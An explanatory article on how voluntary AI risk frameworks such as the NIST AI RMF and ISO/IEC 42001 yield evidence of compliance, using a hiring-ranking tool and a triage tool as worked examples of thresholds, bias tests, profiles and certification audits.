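# How voluntary AI risk management frameworks produce credible evidence of compliance

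## What is a voluntary AI risk management framework, and what counts as evidence of following it?

A voluntary AI risk management framework is published guidance on how an organisation can find, measure and handle the risks of its AI systems, and no law requires anyone to adopt it. One of the best known is the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (NIST AI RMF), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced it in January 2023 as "a guidance document for voluntary use" by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

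A vendor might tell a hospital that its software for sorting emergency patients by urgency is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". This could mean only that somebody at the company has read the framework and agrees with it. It could also mean that the company has a risk policy and a committee that meets. Or it could mean that somebody tested the version the hospital will install on patients like the hospital's own, and found that its mistakes stayed below a limit set beforehand. The hospital could check the policy by reading it, but to check the test it would need the data, the limit and some reason to trust whoever ran it.

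### Framework, standard and law

A framework like NIST's describes good practice and lets organisations decide how much of it to adopt. A standard is a document agreed by a standards body, usually with requirements precise enough to judge whether an organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI governance. It is a management system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a product performs. Adopting a standard is normally voluntary too, though a customer can make it a condition of a contract. A law is mandatory for everyone within its scope.

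NIST wrote its framework to be subordinate to the law. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), one of the framework's opening chapters, organisations should follow existing rules and professional guidelines on acceptable risk, and set a reasonable limit of their own where no such guidelines exist. So if a health regulator has set an error limit for triage software, a vendor that follows the NIST framework must still meet that limit.

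In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to develop its voluntary framework with industry and the public sector. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts before version 1.0 was released. ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write standards jointly. NIST is now replacing version 1.0 of its framework. A White House plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and on 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. US federal documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, because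 President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with a term that the White House considers truer to the technology's capabilities. The legal definition is still the one for AI, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

### Process and performance

A process requirement covers what people do, such as testing the triage tool for bias before release and recording the result. A performance requirement covers what the system does, such as missing no more than 2 in every 100 patients who need immediate care. An organisation can meet either kind without the other. A company that skips the tests may still release a good tool by luck, and one that tests properly may find that its tool performs badly.

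Much of the NIST framework is about process. Under Measure 2.11 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes an organisation should aim for, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A vendor whose tool is less accurate for older patients satisfies that wording once it has measured and recorded the gap, because the measure sets no limit on how large the gap may be.

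Measure 2.6 comes closer to assessing performance. Under it, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear to reach its goals. But Map 1.5 lets the organisation set that tolerance itself. If the triage tool misses 3 in every 100 urgent patients, a vendor with a tolerance of 5 in 100 is within its limit, while a vendor with a tolerance of 1 in 100 exceeds its limit with the same software. NIST left this open deliberately. The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, which AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* reproduces, leaves the choice of metrics and their precise threshold values to human judgement.

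One reason to accept evidence about process is that good performance evidence is hard to get. NIST concedes in *Framing Risk* that experts have not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and a test result only covers the conditions of the test. A customer may learn something from a company's habits about situations that nobody has tested yet.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue for assessing both process and outcomes. In their method, an assessor interviews the people who commissioned, built and use a system, examines the data, models and test results, and then rates the whole against a table of good practices. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The method found problems specific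 to each system, which is encouraging, but two pilots run by its designers are limited evidence. They do not try to show that better process causes better outcomes, which they treat as a widely accepted premise, and they add that proper validation would take long studies across many fields. A hospital that receives only process evidence is relying on the same premise.

### From claim to conclusion

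Assurance means giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim. The process starts with the claim and a set of criteria, the written statements used to judge it. Someone then gathers evidence, such as records, test results and interviews, and someone concludes whether the evidence shows that the criteria are met. NIST's definition of validation, taken from the quality standard ISO 9000, covers most of these steps: confirmation, "through the provision of objective evidence", that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use.

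In an intact chain for the triage tool, the vendor might claim that the current version is safe enough to sort adult patients in an emergency department. The criterion would be that the tool misses no more than 2 in 100 of the patients who need immediate care, with a written definition of "immediate". The evidence would be a comparison of the tool's output with what doctors eventually found in several thousand past cases. The conclusion would be a dated statement, signed by whoever made the comparison, saying whether the tool met the limit.

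The claim "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" fails at the first step because it doesn't specify any criteria. NIST lets users choose among the framework's categories, so a vendor that worked through three of them can use the same phrase as a vendor that worked through them all. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the claim covers the organisation or a particular system. The outcomes under NIST's "govern" heading mostly concern the organisation, whereas those on mapping, measuring and managing risk can apply to a single system. A vendor with excellent company-wide policies may therefore have done very little to address the risks of the triage tool itself.

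Even clear criteria don't help if the evidence concerns something else. NIST warns in *Framing Risk* that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks in real use, that results can change between early and late stages of a system's life, and that people can oversimplify or game a metric. The company that built a system may also measure risk differently from the organisation that runs it, or may not disclose its methods. For the hospital, the most likely problem is that the vendor tested an older version, or tested on patients from a very different population. Measure 1.1 also has organisations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, so a vendor's file can follow it fully and still contain no data on the one risk the hospital cares about.

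A conclusion is unjustified when it is broader than the evidence. An auditor who confirms that a bias test took place has not confirmed that the tool is fair. The overstatement often happens after the audit, when the company reduces a careful finding about one product and one period to a badge on its website.

### Who does the checking

Who draws the conclusion matters a good deal. In a first-party assessment the organisation checks itself, as when the vendor's own engineers test the triage tool. In a second-party assessment the customer checks, as when the hospital runs the tool on its own past cases before it signs. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both, though people use "third-party" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a separate department of the same company.

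Whoever does the checking, the activity itself can take several forms, and sales material tends to blur them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria | A reviewer compares the vendor's incident log with its written incident policy |
| Evaluation | A technical test of what an AI system does | A laboratory runs the triage tool on past cases and counts the urgent patients it missed |
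| Attestation report | A signed opinion by an independent accountant on an organisation's description of its controls | An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report on how the vendor protects patient data |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard | A certifier grants the vendor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body examines that certifier and approves it |

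Any of the three parties can carry out an audit or an evaluation, but certification is by definition a third-party activity, according to the standard for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). An accreditation body can use the same standard as its criteria for assessing certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025). Accreditation is therefore evidence about the certifier, and only indirectly about the vendor. The hospital might collect a genuine SOC 2 report and a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have no figure for how many urgent patients the tool misses.

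"Audit" also has a narrower meaning. Kim and colleagues use it only for examinations of a system's outcomes, which mostly take place after deployment and look for problems. They use "assurance" for work that also covers process and runs throughout development. Other authors call both audits, so when a vendor reports that its tool "passed an audit", the hospital has to ask what the auditor examined.

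Outside assessors have less of a stake in the result than the vendor's engineers, but they may never see the training data, test failures and internal arguments that the engineers can see. Under Measure 1.3 of NIST's framework, regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers of the system, or both. A vendor can therefore follow the framework without using outside assessors.

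### What "compliance" can mean when nobody certifies it

NIST does not certify anyone against its framework, inspect the triage tool or set a pass mark. It says the framework's actions are not a checklist, and it tells organisations in its FAQ that they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like from the Playbook, a companion collection of practical advice. Other bodies can issue certificates that draw on the framework. The RAI Institute, for example, runs a certification programme that incorporates the framework's concepts. But such a certificate shows that a company met the institute's own criteria, and NIST has not vouched for the result.

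"Complying" with the NIST AI RMF therefore means achieving outcomes that the organisation has largely chosen, at risk levels it has largely set. Existing law still limits these choices, and NIST wrote that development and deployment should stop where a system presents unacceptable risk, such as when severe harm is occurring. In most other cases, the organisation decides what risk is unacceptable.

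NIST has a fair reason for letting organizations set their own risk thresholds, even though they benefit from meeting them. Acceptable risk depends heavily on how a system is used. An error limit suitable for filing invoices would not be suitable for detecting heart attacks, and a single limit for all AI systems would be wrong for nearly all of them. Because measurement methods are still unsettled, a fixed threshold might also suggest more precision than they can provide.

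The flexibility is most harmful when the organisation doesn't disclose its choices. Once the vendor discloses which outcomes it selected and what tolerance it set, the hospital can check the evidence against them and object if the tolerance is too loose. One way to disclose these choices is in a profile, a version of the framework filled in for one sector, technology or organisation. NIST (2025) encourages users to write profiles and gives hiring as an example. A profile for emergency triage could state the error limit, the patient groups to test and the records to keep. The vendor's statement would then refer to specific criteria, and the hospital could ask who tested the tool against them, which version they tested and what the results were.

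## How does a flexible framework become concrete work over a system's life?

The practical part of the NIST AI RMF is a list of 72 short statements called subcategories. Each describes something that should be true of an organisation that handles AI risk well, such as having a way to inventory its AI systems (Govern 1.6). No subcategory names a particular test, deadline or job title, so an organisation that adopts one still has to decide who will do what, and what result would be good enough.

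Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants. A chain of shops buys it and interviews the highest-ranked applicants for sales jobs. If both organisations want to follow the NIST framework, they have to settle between them many details that it leaves open.

### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups the subcategories into 19 categories, and the categories into four functions.

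| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | Example for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and responsibilities | 6 | 19 | Names the executive who answers for the tool |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm | 5 | 18 | Writes down that the tool is for sales jobs only |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 | Compares how often women and men reach the interview list |
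| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and follows up | 4 | 13 | Withdraws an update that made the tool less fair |

Measure 2, the category on evaluating systems for trustworthiness, has 13 subcategories, as many as the whole Manage function. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then do Map, then move on to Measure or Manage, and to repeat the cycle as things change, though it allows any order once governance is in place. By the end of Map, the software company should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the tool, though it won't have tested anything yet.

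NIST has announced a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, so the wording of these items may soon change. The overall structure seems to carry over, because the image accompanying the announcement shows the same four functions. Govern 3 is an obvious candidate for rewriting because it concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, which the White House wants removed from the framework. NIST changes the first digit of the version number for major revisions and the second for minor ones. A company that claims alignment should therefore say which version it means, or a customer in 2027 may check the claim against the wrong one.

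### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

Much of Measure consists of examining a system for seven characteristics. NIST starts with whether it is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. A trustworthy system is also safe, is secure against attacks and recovers from faults, protects privacy, and treats people fairly. NIST calls a system accountable and transparent if people can find out about it and who answers for it, and explainable and interpretable if they can understand how it works and what its output means. The importance of each characteristic depends on the use. For software that ranks job applicants, safety is a minor concern, because NIST defines it in terms of danger to life, health, property or the environment. Security matters more, since an applicant might hide keywords in white text to move up the list. Transparency would include telling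 applicants that software ranked them, and interpretability would let a recruiter see why one applicant ranked above another.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. The ranking tool illustrates why. A program that shuffled the applicants at random would put women and men on the interview list at about the same rate, so it would do well on a simple fairness test. But its rankings would not help the shops find people who can sell.

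The characteristics can also conflict. To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which many would rather keep private. Correcting a disadvantage may then create a legal problem. NIST warns in its Playbook that some debiasing techniques that rely on demographic information could be in tension with the ban on intentional discrimination. NIST acknowledges that analysis can reveal such trade-offs without settling them, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It wants organisations to settle them openly and be able to justify the result. For the ranking tool, that probably means keeping a signed explanation of the choice in the file.

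### The ranking tool from planning to monitoring

NIST adapted its stages of an AI system's life from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The stages are planning and design, data collection, model building, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. An appendix lists the kinds of people who take part in each. For design alone it lists well over a dozen, including data scientists, product managers, funders and members of affected communities, but it doesn't specify which of them makes the final decision. The clearest assignment of responsibility is in Govern 2.3, which makes the organisation's executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. The organisation decides how to assign responsibilities below that level, so the job titles that follow are only one plausible arrangement.

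At the planning stage, the company's product manager, an employment lawyer and somebody who has hired shop staff decide what the tool is for. They limit it to sales jobs and leave the final hiring decision to a recruiter. Under Map 1.1, they also write down the applicable laws and their assumptions. They should ask whether they need AI at all, since Manage 2.1 has organisations consider workable alternatives without it. NIST's Playbook also notes that an AI system may not be the right solution to a business problem. A short questionnaire for every applicant might do nearly as well. The record from this stage is a statement of purpose, a note of the risk the company is willing to accept, and a dated decision to go ahead.

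Next, the data team chooses the past applications the tool will learn from. If the team trains it to predict whom the shops' managers hired, the tool will copy their preferences. NIST calls this kind of problem systemic bias and notes that it can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. The team could instead train the tool to predict who sold well after a year in the job, but it would have no sales data for the applicants the managers rejected. Either choice is defensible, but the team should keep a description of the data that covers where they came from, which years and groups they include, and what is missing.

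Companies document their datasets and models in many different ways, which makes the documentation hard to compare. NIST is drafting a text on how to write it, and plans to submit the finished text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work.

During model building, the lead engineer chooses the method and decides which facts about an applicant the tool may use. If the company builds on another firm's language model, it also examines the legal risks of that component (Map 4.1) and keeps monitoring the model after release (Manage 3.2), because the supplier may change it. The version history is the most useful record at this stage, because without it nobody can later connect a test result to the software a customer is running.

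Different people should then verify and validate the model. NIST's *Audience* (2023), the framework's chapter on roles, describes separating them from those who build and use the model as best practice. According to an appendix to the framework, they should ideally also be separate from those who carry out the tests. A large company can manage this, but a start-up with twelve employees probably can't, and NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges. This stage produces the test report.

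At deployment, the buyer makes some of the most important decisions. The shop chain's head of human resources decides how far down the ranking the chain will interview, what to tell applicants, and whether a recruiter can overrule the tool. The software company may know little about these decisions, since developers often have no information on how customers will use a system. While NIST was drafting the framework, a commenter objected that its life-cycle figure left buyers out. The revised figure in the Center for Inclusive Change's *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle* gives buyers their own stages for procurement, deployment, operation and handling grievances. Version 1.0 of the framework lists procurement in an appendix as a kind of task.

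A vendor's assurances often depend on what the buyer does. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, says that its plagiarism detector never drops a candidate automatically and that customers can review a detailed report before deciding. HackerRank can vouch for the first claim, but only a customer's records could show whether its recruiters read the report or simply reject everyone the detector flags. The same goes for the ranking tool. Under Map 3.5 an organisation defines, assesses and documents how people will oversee the system, and the shop chain would need a log of how often its recruiters departed from the ranking, and why.

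Once the tool is running, someone at the chain compares the interview rates of different groups each month, and someone at the software company watches for changes in the tool's behaviour. NIST's subcategories for this stage include a way for applicants to report problems and appeal (Measure 3.3) and a mechanism for switching the system off, with a person responsible for using it (Manage 2.4). If the chain opens shops in a new region, the applicants there may differ from those in the training data, and the tool may perform worse even though nobody has changed the software. This stage produces monitoring logs, complaints and incident reports, which the chain should keep after it retires the tool because a rejected applicant may still challenge the decision.

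Guidance for this stage is less settled than the list of subcategories suggests. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas that still need work, including monitoring, evidence collection, and the division of responsibility between model developers, deployers and users. For the ranking tool, that division would determine whether the software company or the shop chain has to investigate when an applicant complains.

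### From the wording on bias to a release decision

Measure 2.11, the subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias, covers only the issues that the organisation identified under Map. If the planners of a hiring tool never considered applicants with disabilities, the testers can leave those applicants out and still satisfy the wording, even though the omission would be serious. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

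To run a test, the company first needs a metric. A common one in hiring starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through:

selection rate = applicants selected from the group ÷ all applicants from the group

The tester then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group that did best. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means a larger gap.

The company next needs a threshold, which NIST doesn't supply but US employment practice does. NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (2022) quotes the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures, which flag any race, sex or ethnic group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This "four-fifths rule" is a screening test for possible discrimination, and passing it does not make a tool lawful. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must prove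 that a gap is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant. The company's lawyer has to follow such questions under Govern 1.1, which covers legal requirements.

The company might fill in the remaining blanks as follows.

| Element | What NIST provides | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Leaves the choice to human judgement | Ratio of selection rates by sex and ethnic group, when the top 30% get interviews |
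| Threshold | Map 1.5: the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance | No ratio below 0.80 |
| Owner | Govern 2.1: the organisation documents roles and responsibilities | The head of testing, who does not report to the product manager |
| Test report | Measure 2.1: the organisation documents test sets, metrics and tools | A dated report that names the software version and the applications used |
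| Decision | Manage 1.1: the organisation determines whether deployment should proceed | A named executive signs the release or the refusal |

Suppose the testers take 2,000 past applications to the shop chain, half from women and half from men. Using past applications helps with Measure 2.3, under which the organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. The tool selects the top 30%, or 600 people, of whom 250 are women and 350 are men. The selection rates are 25% for women and 35% for men, a ratio of 0.71, so the version fails.

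The testers look for the cause and find that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which more of the women had. The engineers remove that factor, and the new version selects 280 women and 320 men, a ratio of 0.875, which is above the threshold. The testers also have to check that the new version still predicts sales performance about as well as the old one did, or the company will have improved one characteristic by making another worse.

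Someone then tests a stricter cut-off. If the chain interviews only the top 10%, the new version selects 80 women and 120 men, and the ratio drops to 0.67, so software that passed at the earlier setting now fails. Under NIST's Manage 1.3, the company can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. Here the executive avoids it by releasing the tool only to customers who agree to interview at least the top 30%. Under Manage 1.4, the company also tells buyers about the remaining risk, so the shop chain should receive the 10% result along with the better one.

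An outsider can check a good deal from this file, because the report gives the version, the data, the cut-off, the numbers and the name of the person who decided. The dates matter just as much. NIST lets organisations carry out the functions in almost any order, so a company could see a ratio of 0.71, set its tolerance at 0.70 the next day, and stay within the wording of the framework. A threshold dated before the test is much better evidence than one dated after it.

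Some companies publish part of such a file because a law requires them to have an audit. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a yearly bias audit of tools that substantially assist or replace hiring decisions, and HackerRank has published a summary of the results for its plagiarism detector on its website. For a tool that law doesn't cover, the company decides whether to test it and whether to show anyone the results. NIST's Playbook suggests that organisations document, among other things, which metrics they have developed to measure the system's performance, and a customer could sensibly ask about this too.

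### Profiles and crosswalks

Few organisations want to work through the framework's 72 subcategories from scratch, and a profile does some of that work in advance. A use-case profile covers one setting, such as fair housing, one of NIST's examples. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share, such as large language models or procurement. NIST's workshop slides distinguish both from a single organisation's own use of the framework, such as a bank applying it to face recognition for new customers.

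Companies can also use profiles to plan. A current profile describes what an organisation does now, and a target profile describes what it wants to do. The software company's current profile might record that it tests its tool for differences between women and men. Its target profile might add ethnicity, age and disability. The difference between the two profiles is a list of work to do. A customer who sees both, with dates, can check a year later whether the company did the work.

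NIST published a cross-sectoral profile for generative AI in July 2024. It describes 12 risks, including harmful bias and "confabulation", which is false content that a model states with confidence. It also attaches just over 200 suggested actions to individual subcategories of the framework. The profile would apply to the ranking tool if a language model read the applications, because the model might credit an applicant with a qualification that isn't in the application. The actions make the framework more specific about what to test and record, but they don't set an acceptable rate of invented qualifications.

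The US Treasury's version for financial services followed in February 2026. According to a trade body's note, it has 230 control objectives, which are statements of what a safeguard should achieve. That is about three for every subcategory in NIST's list, so a bank has much less room to avoid an item by interpreting it loosely. But the count is little indication of whether the objectives set thresholds for acceptable results. An objective to test lending models for bias every quarter is more precise than Measure 2.11, but a bank could still meet it with a model that treats some borrowers badly.

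NIST is planning more profiles. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, still updated) lists a concept note for one on critical infrastructure. NIST also has an AI profile in draft for its older Cybersecurity Framework. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the December 2025 draft applies three areas of concern, "Secure", "Detect" and "Thwart", to that framework's existing outcomes. A company that claims to follow "NIST's AI profile" could mean this one or the generative AI profile, which belongs to a different framework.

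A crosswalk is a table that pairs the items of one framework with those of another, so that a company can use one piece of work for both. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security and privacy controls, has a crosswalk to the NIST AI RMF that describes each pairing in terms from set theory. In its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), Govern 1 is a "subset of" one control and only "intersects with" two others. If an item is a subset of a control, an organisation that has fully implemented the control has covered the item. If the two only intersect, part of the item lies outside the control, and the organisation needs further evidence for that part.

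Sales material tends to blur this distinction. Suppose the software company already reviews who can open its applicant database, and a crosswalk pairs this control with a NIST item on privacy. The access review is evidence about who can see the data, but not about whether the tool can infer a pregnancy from a gap in somebody's work history, which the same item might also cover. A crosswalk helps a company find evidence it already has, but someone still has to judge whether that evidence covers the item.

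### Can a careless company fail?

The usual objection is that a careful company and a careless one can both claim alignment. Suppose a competitor of the software company tests its own ranking tool on 200 invented applications for office jobs. It records a ratio of 0.6, sets its tolerance at 0.5 and has an executive accept the remaining risk. The competitor has evaluated bias, documented the results, set a tolerance and made a decision, so its records look much like those of the software company, which rejected a version at 0.71.

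The objection is right about the outcome but slightly overstates what the text allows. On any fair reading, the competitor fails some items on NIST's list. Its test falls short of Measure 2.3 because invented applications for office jobs are not similar to real applications for sales jobs. If the competitor has no way to switch the tool off, it also falls short of Manage 2.4. Its risk tolerance is hard to defend too, because NIST tells organisations to follow existing guidelines on acceptable risk where there are any, and in US hiring the four-fifths rule is an obvious candidate. A company that claimed to satisfy all 72 subcategories could be shown to fail several.

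But NIST lets users choose among the 72, so the competitor can leave out Measure 2.3 without comment. And since nobody certifies alignment, nobody is responsible for ruling that a tolerance of 0.5 is unreasonable. NIST itself accepts that a framework like this one may be of little use in some settings until people have worked out how to set a risk tolerance for them.

I think profiles can close this gap, but it depends on who writes them. If employers, software companies and applicants' groups agreed on a hiring profile, it could make Measure 2.3 compulsory for anyone who claims the profile, and it could fix the metric, the cut-off and a minimum ratio of 0.80. The competitor would then fail at 0.6, and any customer with the test report could see it. But NIST prescribes no template, and it defines a profile as reflecting the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The competitor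 could therefore write its own profile with a minimum of 0.5.

A fixed threshold also has drawbacks, some of which affect careful companies. A single shop that receives applications from six women and six men, and interviews two of the women and three of the men, has a ratio of 0.67. Interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1. A rule that suits a chain with thousands of applicants makes little sense for that shop, so the profile would need exceptions, and each exception gives careless companies a way to avoid the rule. A company that has just passed the threshold, at 0.81, also has less reason to look for the cause of the remaining gap. The threshold may also become outdated, because experts still disagree about how to measure these risks and a sector that took two years to agree on a number will be slow to reconsider it.

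Agreement on a threshold is hard to get because the companies that would have to meet it usually help write it. NIST's cybersecurity profile for semiconductor manufacturers may illustrate this. NIST released a draft in February 2025 and revised it after comments. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the second draft drops the tables that rated how critical items were and clarifies that the profile is voluntary and non-regulatory. The bulletin attributes the changes to community feedback but doesn't say who wanted them or why, and the tables may simply have been poor. Still, the revision removed detail that would have helped an outsider tell important omissions from minor ones.

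Even a strict hiring profile would be voluntary. The competitor could ignore it and keep describing its tool as aligned with the NIST AI RMF, and that claim would be no less true than before. The profile would distinguish the two companies only once buyers like the shop chain asked for it by name and rejected a general claim of alignment.

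## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate certify, and how is it earned?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is an independent certifier's statement that an organisation manages its AI in line with that standard, within the scope written on the certificate. It covers the organisation's policies, assessments and checks, but not whether any particular system is safe, accurate or fair.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate closes one gap in the NIST AI RMF, which lets a company leave items out without telling anyone. To earn one, a company must meet the standard's core requirements, give written reasons for any listed safeguard it omits, and let outside auditors compare its paperwork with what its staff do. But the company still sets its own limits on risk, so the software company that built the tool for ranking job applicants could earn a certificate, and perhaps its careless competitor could too.

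### The requirements in clauses 4 to 10

The standard's requirements start at clause 4, after three clauses on scope, references and definitions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical Indian edition. A European edition followed in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, but adoption as a European standard does not by itself make it a way to comply with EU law.

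| Clause | What the organisation has to do | A record that an auditor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Decide its role (developer, provider or user of AI) and the boundaries of its management system | The written scope |
| 5 Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess risks and impacts, choose safeguards | The statement of applicability |
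| 7 Support | Provide money, competent staff and control of documents | Evidence of staff training or experience |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes | The results of each assessment |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor, run internal audits, have top management review the system | Internal audit reports |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Records of corrective action |

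ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with other ISO management standards. A company already certified for information security under ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore extend its committees, audits and document controls to AI.

Clause 6 matters most to a buyer. The organisation first writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies its risks, estimates how each could affect the organisation, individuals and society, judges how likely each is where possible, and compares the result with the criteria. The method must give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. For the ranking tool, one risk would be that women reach the interview list less often than men, and the criterion could be the 0.80 ratio the company chose earlier.

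The AI system impact assessment focuses on people outside the organisation. The organisation assesses how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and considers the results in its risk assessment. One foreseeable misuse of the ranking tool is a shop manager rejecting everyone below the cut-off without reading their applications. The organisation must document the results but decides which outsiders may see them.

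### Controls, and the reasons for leaving them out

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a rule that nobody releases software without a signed test report. According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the intended effect. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings, from AI policies to relations with suppliers and customers. They include a process for staff to report concerns (A.3.3), event logs while a system is in use (A.6.2.8) and a way for outsiders to report harm (A.8.3).

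An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It decides which controls its risks call for, checks them against Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing, and adds its own where the list does not cover a risk. It records these decisions in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A designated manager then approves the risk treatment plan and accepts the remaining risks.

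Some exclusions are easy to defend. A shop chain that buys the ranking tool and never trains a model has little use for a control on preparing training data. The software company would find it harder to justify leaving out A.8.3 on the grounds that applicants deal with the shops and not with the company. The shops may not know how to investigate a complaint about the software, so an auditor could reasonably reject that reason. A buyer who reads the statement can at least see the omission. The standard also lets an organisation exclude a control for one system only, so the buyer should check whether an exclusion applies to the product it is buying.

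Control A.6.2.4 is the closest to product quality. Under it, the organisation defines how it will verify and validate a system and specifies the criteria. The guidance in Annex B suggests that the criteria could include acceptable error rates and that test data should represent the intended use. If a system can't meet the criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies, but the guidance does not call for withholding the product.

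An auditor could therefore question the careless competitor's test on invented applications. The competitor would also have to explain how its minimum ratio of 0.5 fits with US employment guidelines, since clause 4 covers applicable legal requirements. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor could not cite one against the competitor if it ran a proper test and argued well enough for 0.5.

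### From application to certificate

The certification procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The company first proposes a scope, meaning the activities, products and sites the certificate should cover. A company with two products can ask for a certificate that covers only one. The certifier uses the proposed scope to choose auditors and calculate how long the audit will take.

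In stage 1, the auditors review documents and judge whether the company is ready. They read the policy, the assessments and the statement of applicability, and check that internal audits and management reviews are under way. If the impact assessment for the ranking tool covers recruiters but not applicants, the auditors warn the company that the omission could count against it later.

In Stage 2, the auditors interview staff and follow individual cases through the records to see whether people do what the documents describe. For a release of the ranking tool, they might start with the signed approval and work back to the test report, the test data and the criteria, checking that the dates are in the right order. The dates should reveal a threshold written the day after a bad result.

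Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the company made 40 releases last year and skipped the bias test for 4 of them. If the auditors pick 6 release files at random, the probability that they see none of the bad ones is:

(34 × 33 × 32 × 31) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.51

They would miss the problem about half the time, or about 22% of the time with 12 files. Real auditors don't pick files purely at random, and a good one will look hardest at rushed releases. Even so, ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that an audit based on samples cannot guarantee complete conformity.

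If the auditors find that the company hasn't met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One unsigned release is probably minor, but if nobody has ever checked signatures, the nonconformity is major. Under clause 10, the company corrects the failure, looks for its cause and checks for similar failures. It might find that the person who signs releases was on holiday and had no deputy. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has fixed any major nonconformity. If the certifier can't verify this within six months, it repeats stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the company's plan for fixing it.

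Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier returns for a narrower surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before renewal. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and reported in November 2025 that it had completed its first surveillance audit "with no findings". This means the auditors found nothing to record in what they examined, and it is not a test result for Amazon's AI services.

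A full renewal audit comes before the certificate expires. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so no certificate could have reached the end of its three-year term before December 2026. In February 2026, Integral Ad Science, which checks online advertising, announced its "annual recertification" in *IAS Achieves ISO 42001:2023 Recertification for AI Management System*. This was most likely a yearly surveillance audit, together with an extension of the certificate's scope to two more products, rather than a full renewal.

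### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 apply to certifiers of management systems in any field, from hospital catering to AI. ISO/IEC published a supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, on 7 July 2025, eight months after AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. BSI, the British standards body, calls AI management "a new certification market", which is one reason to specify what auditors need to know.

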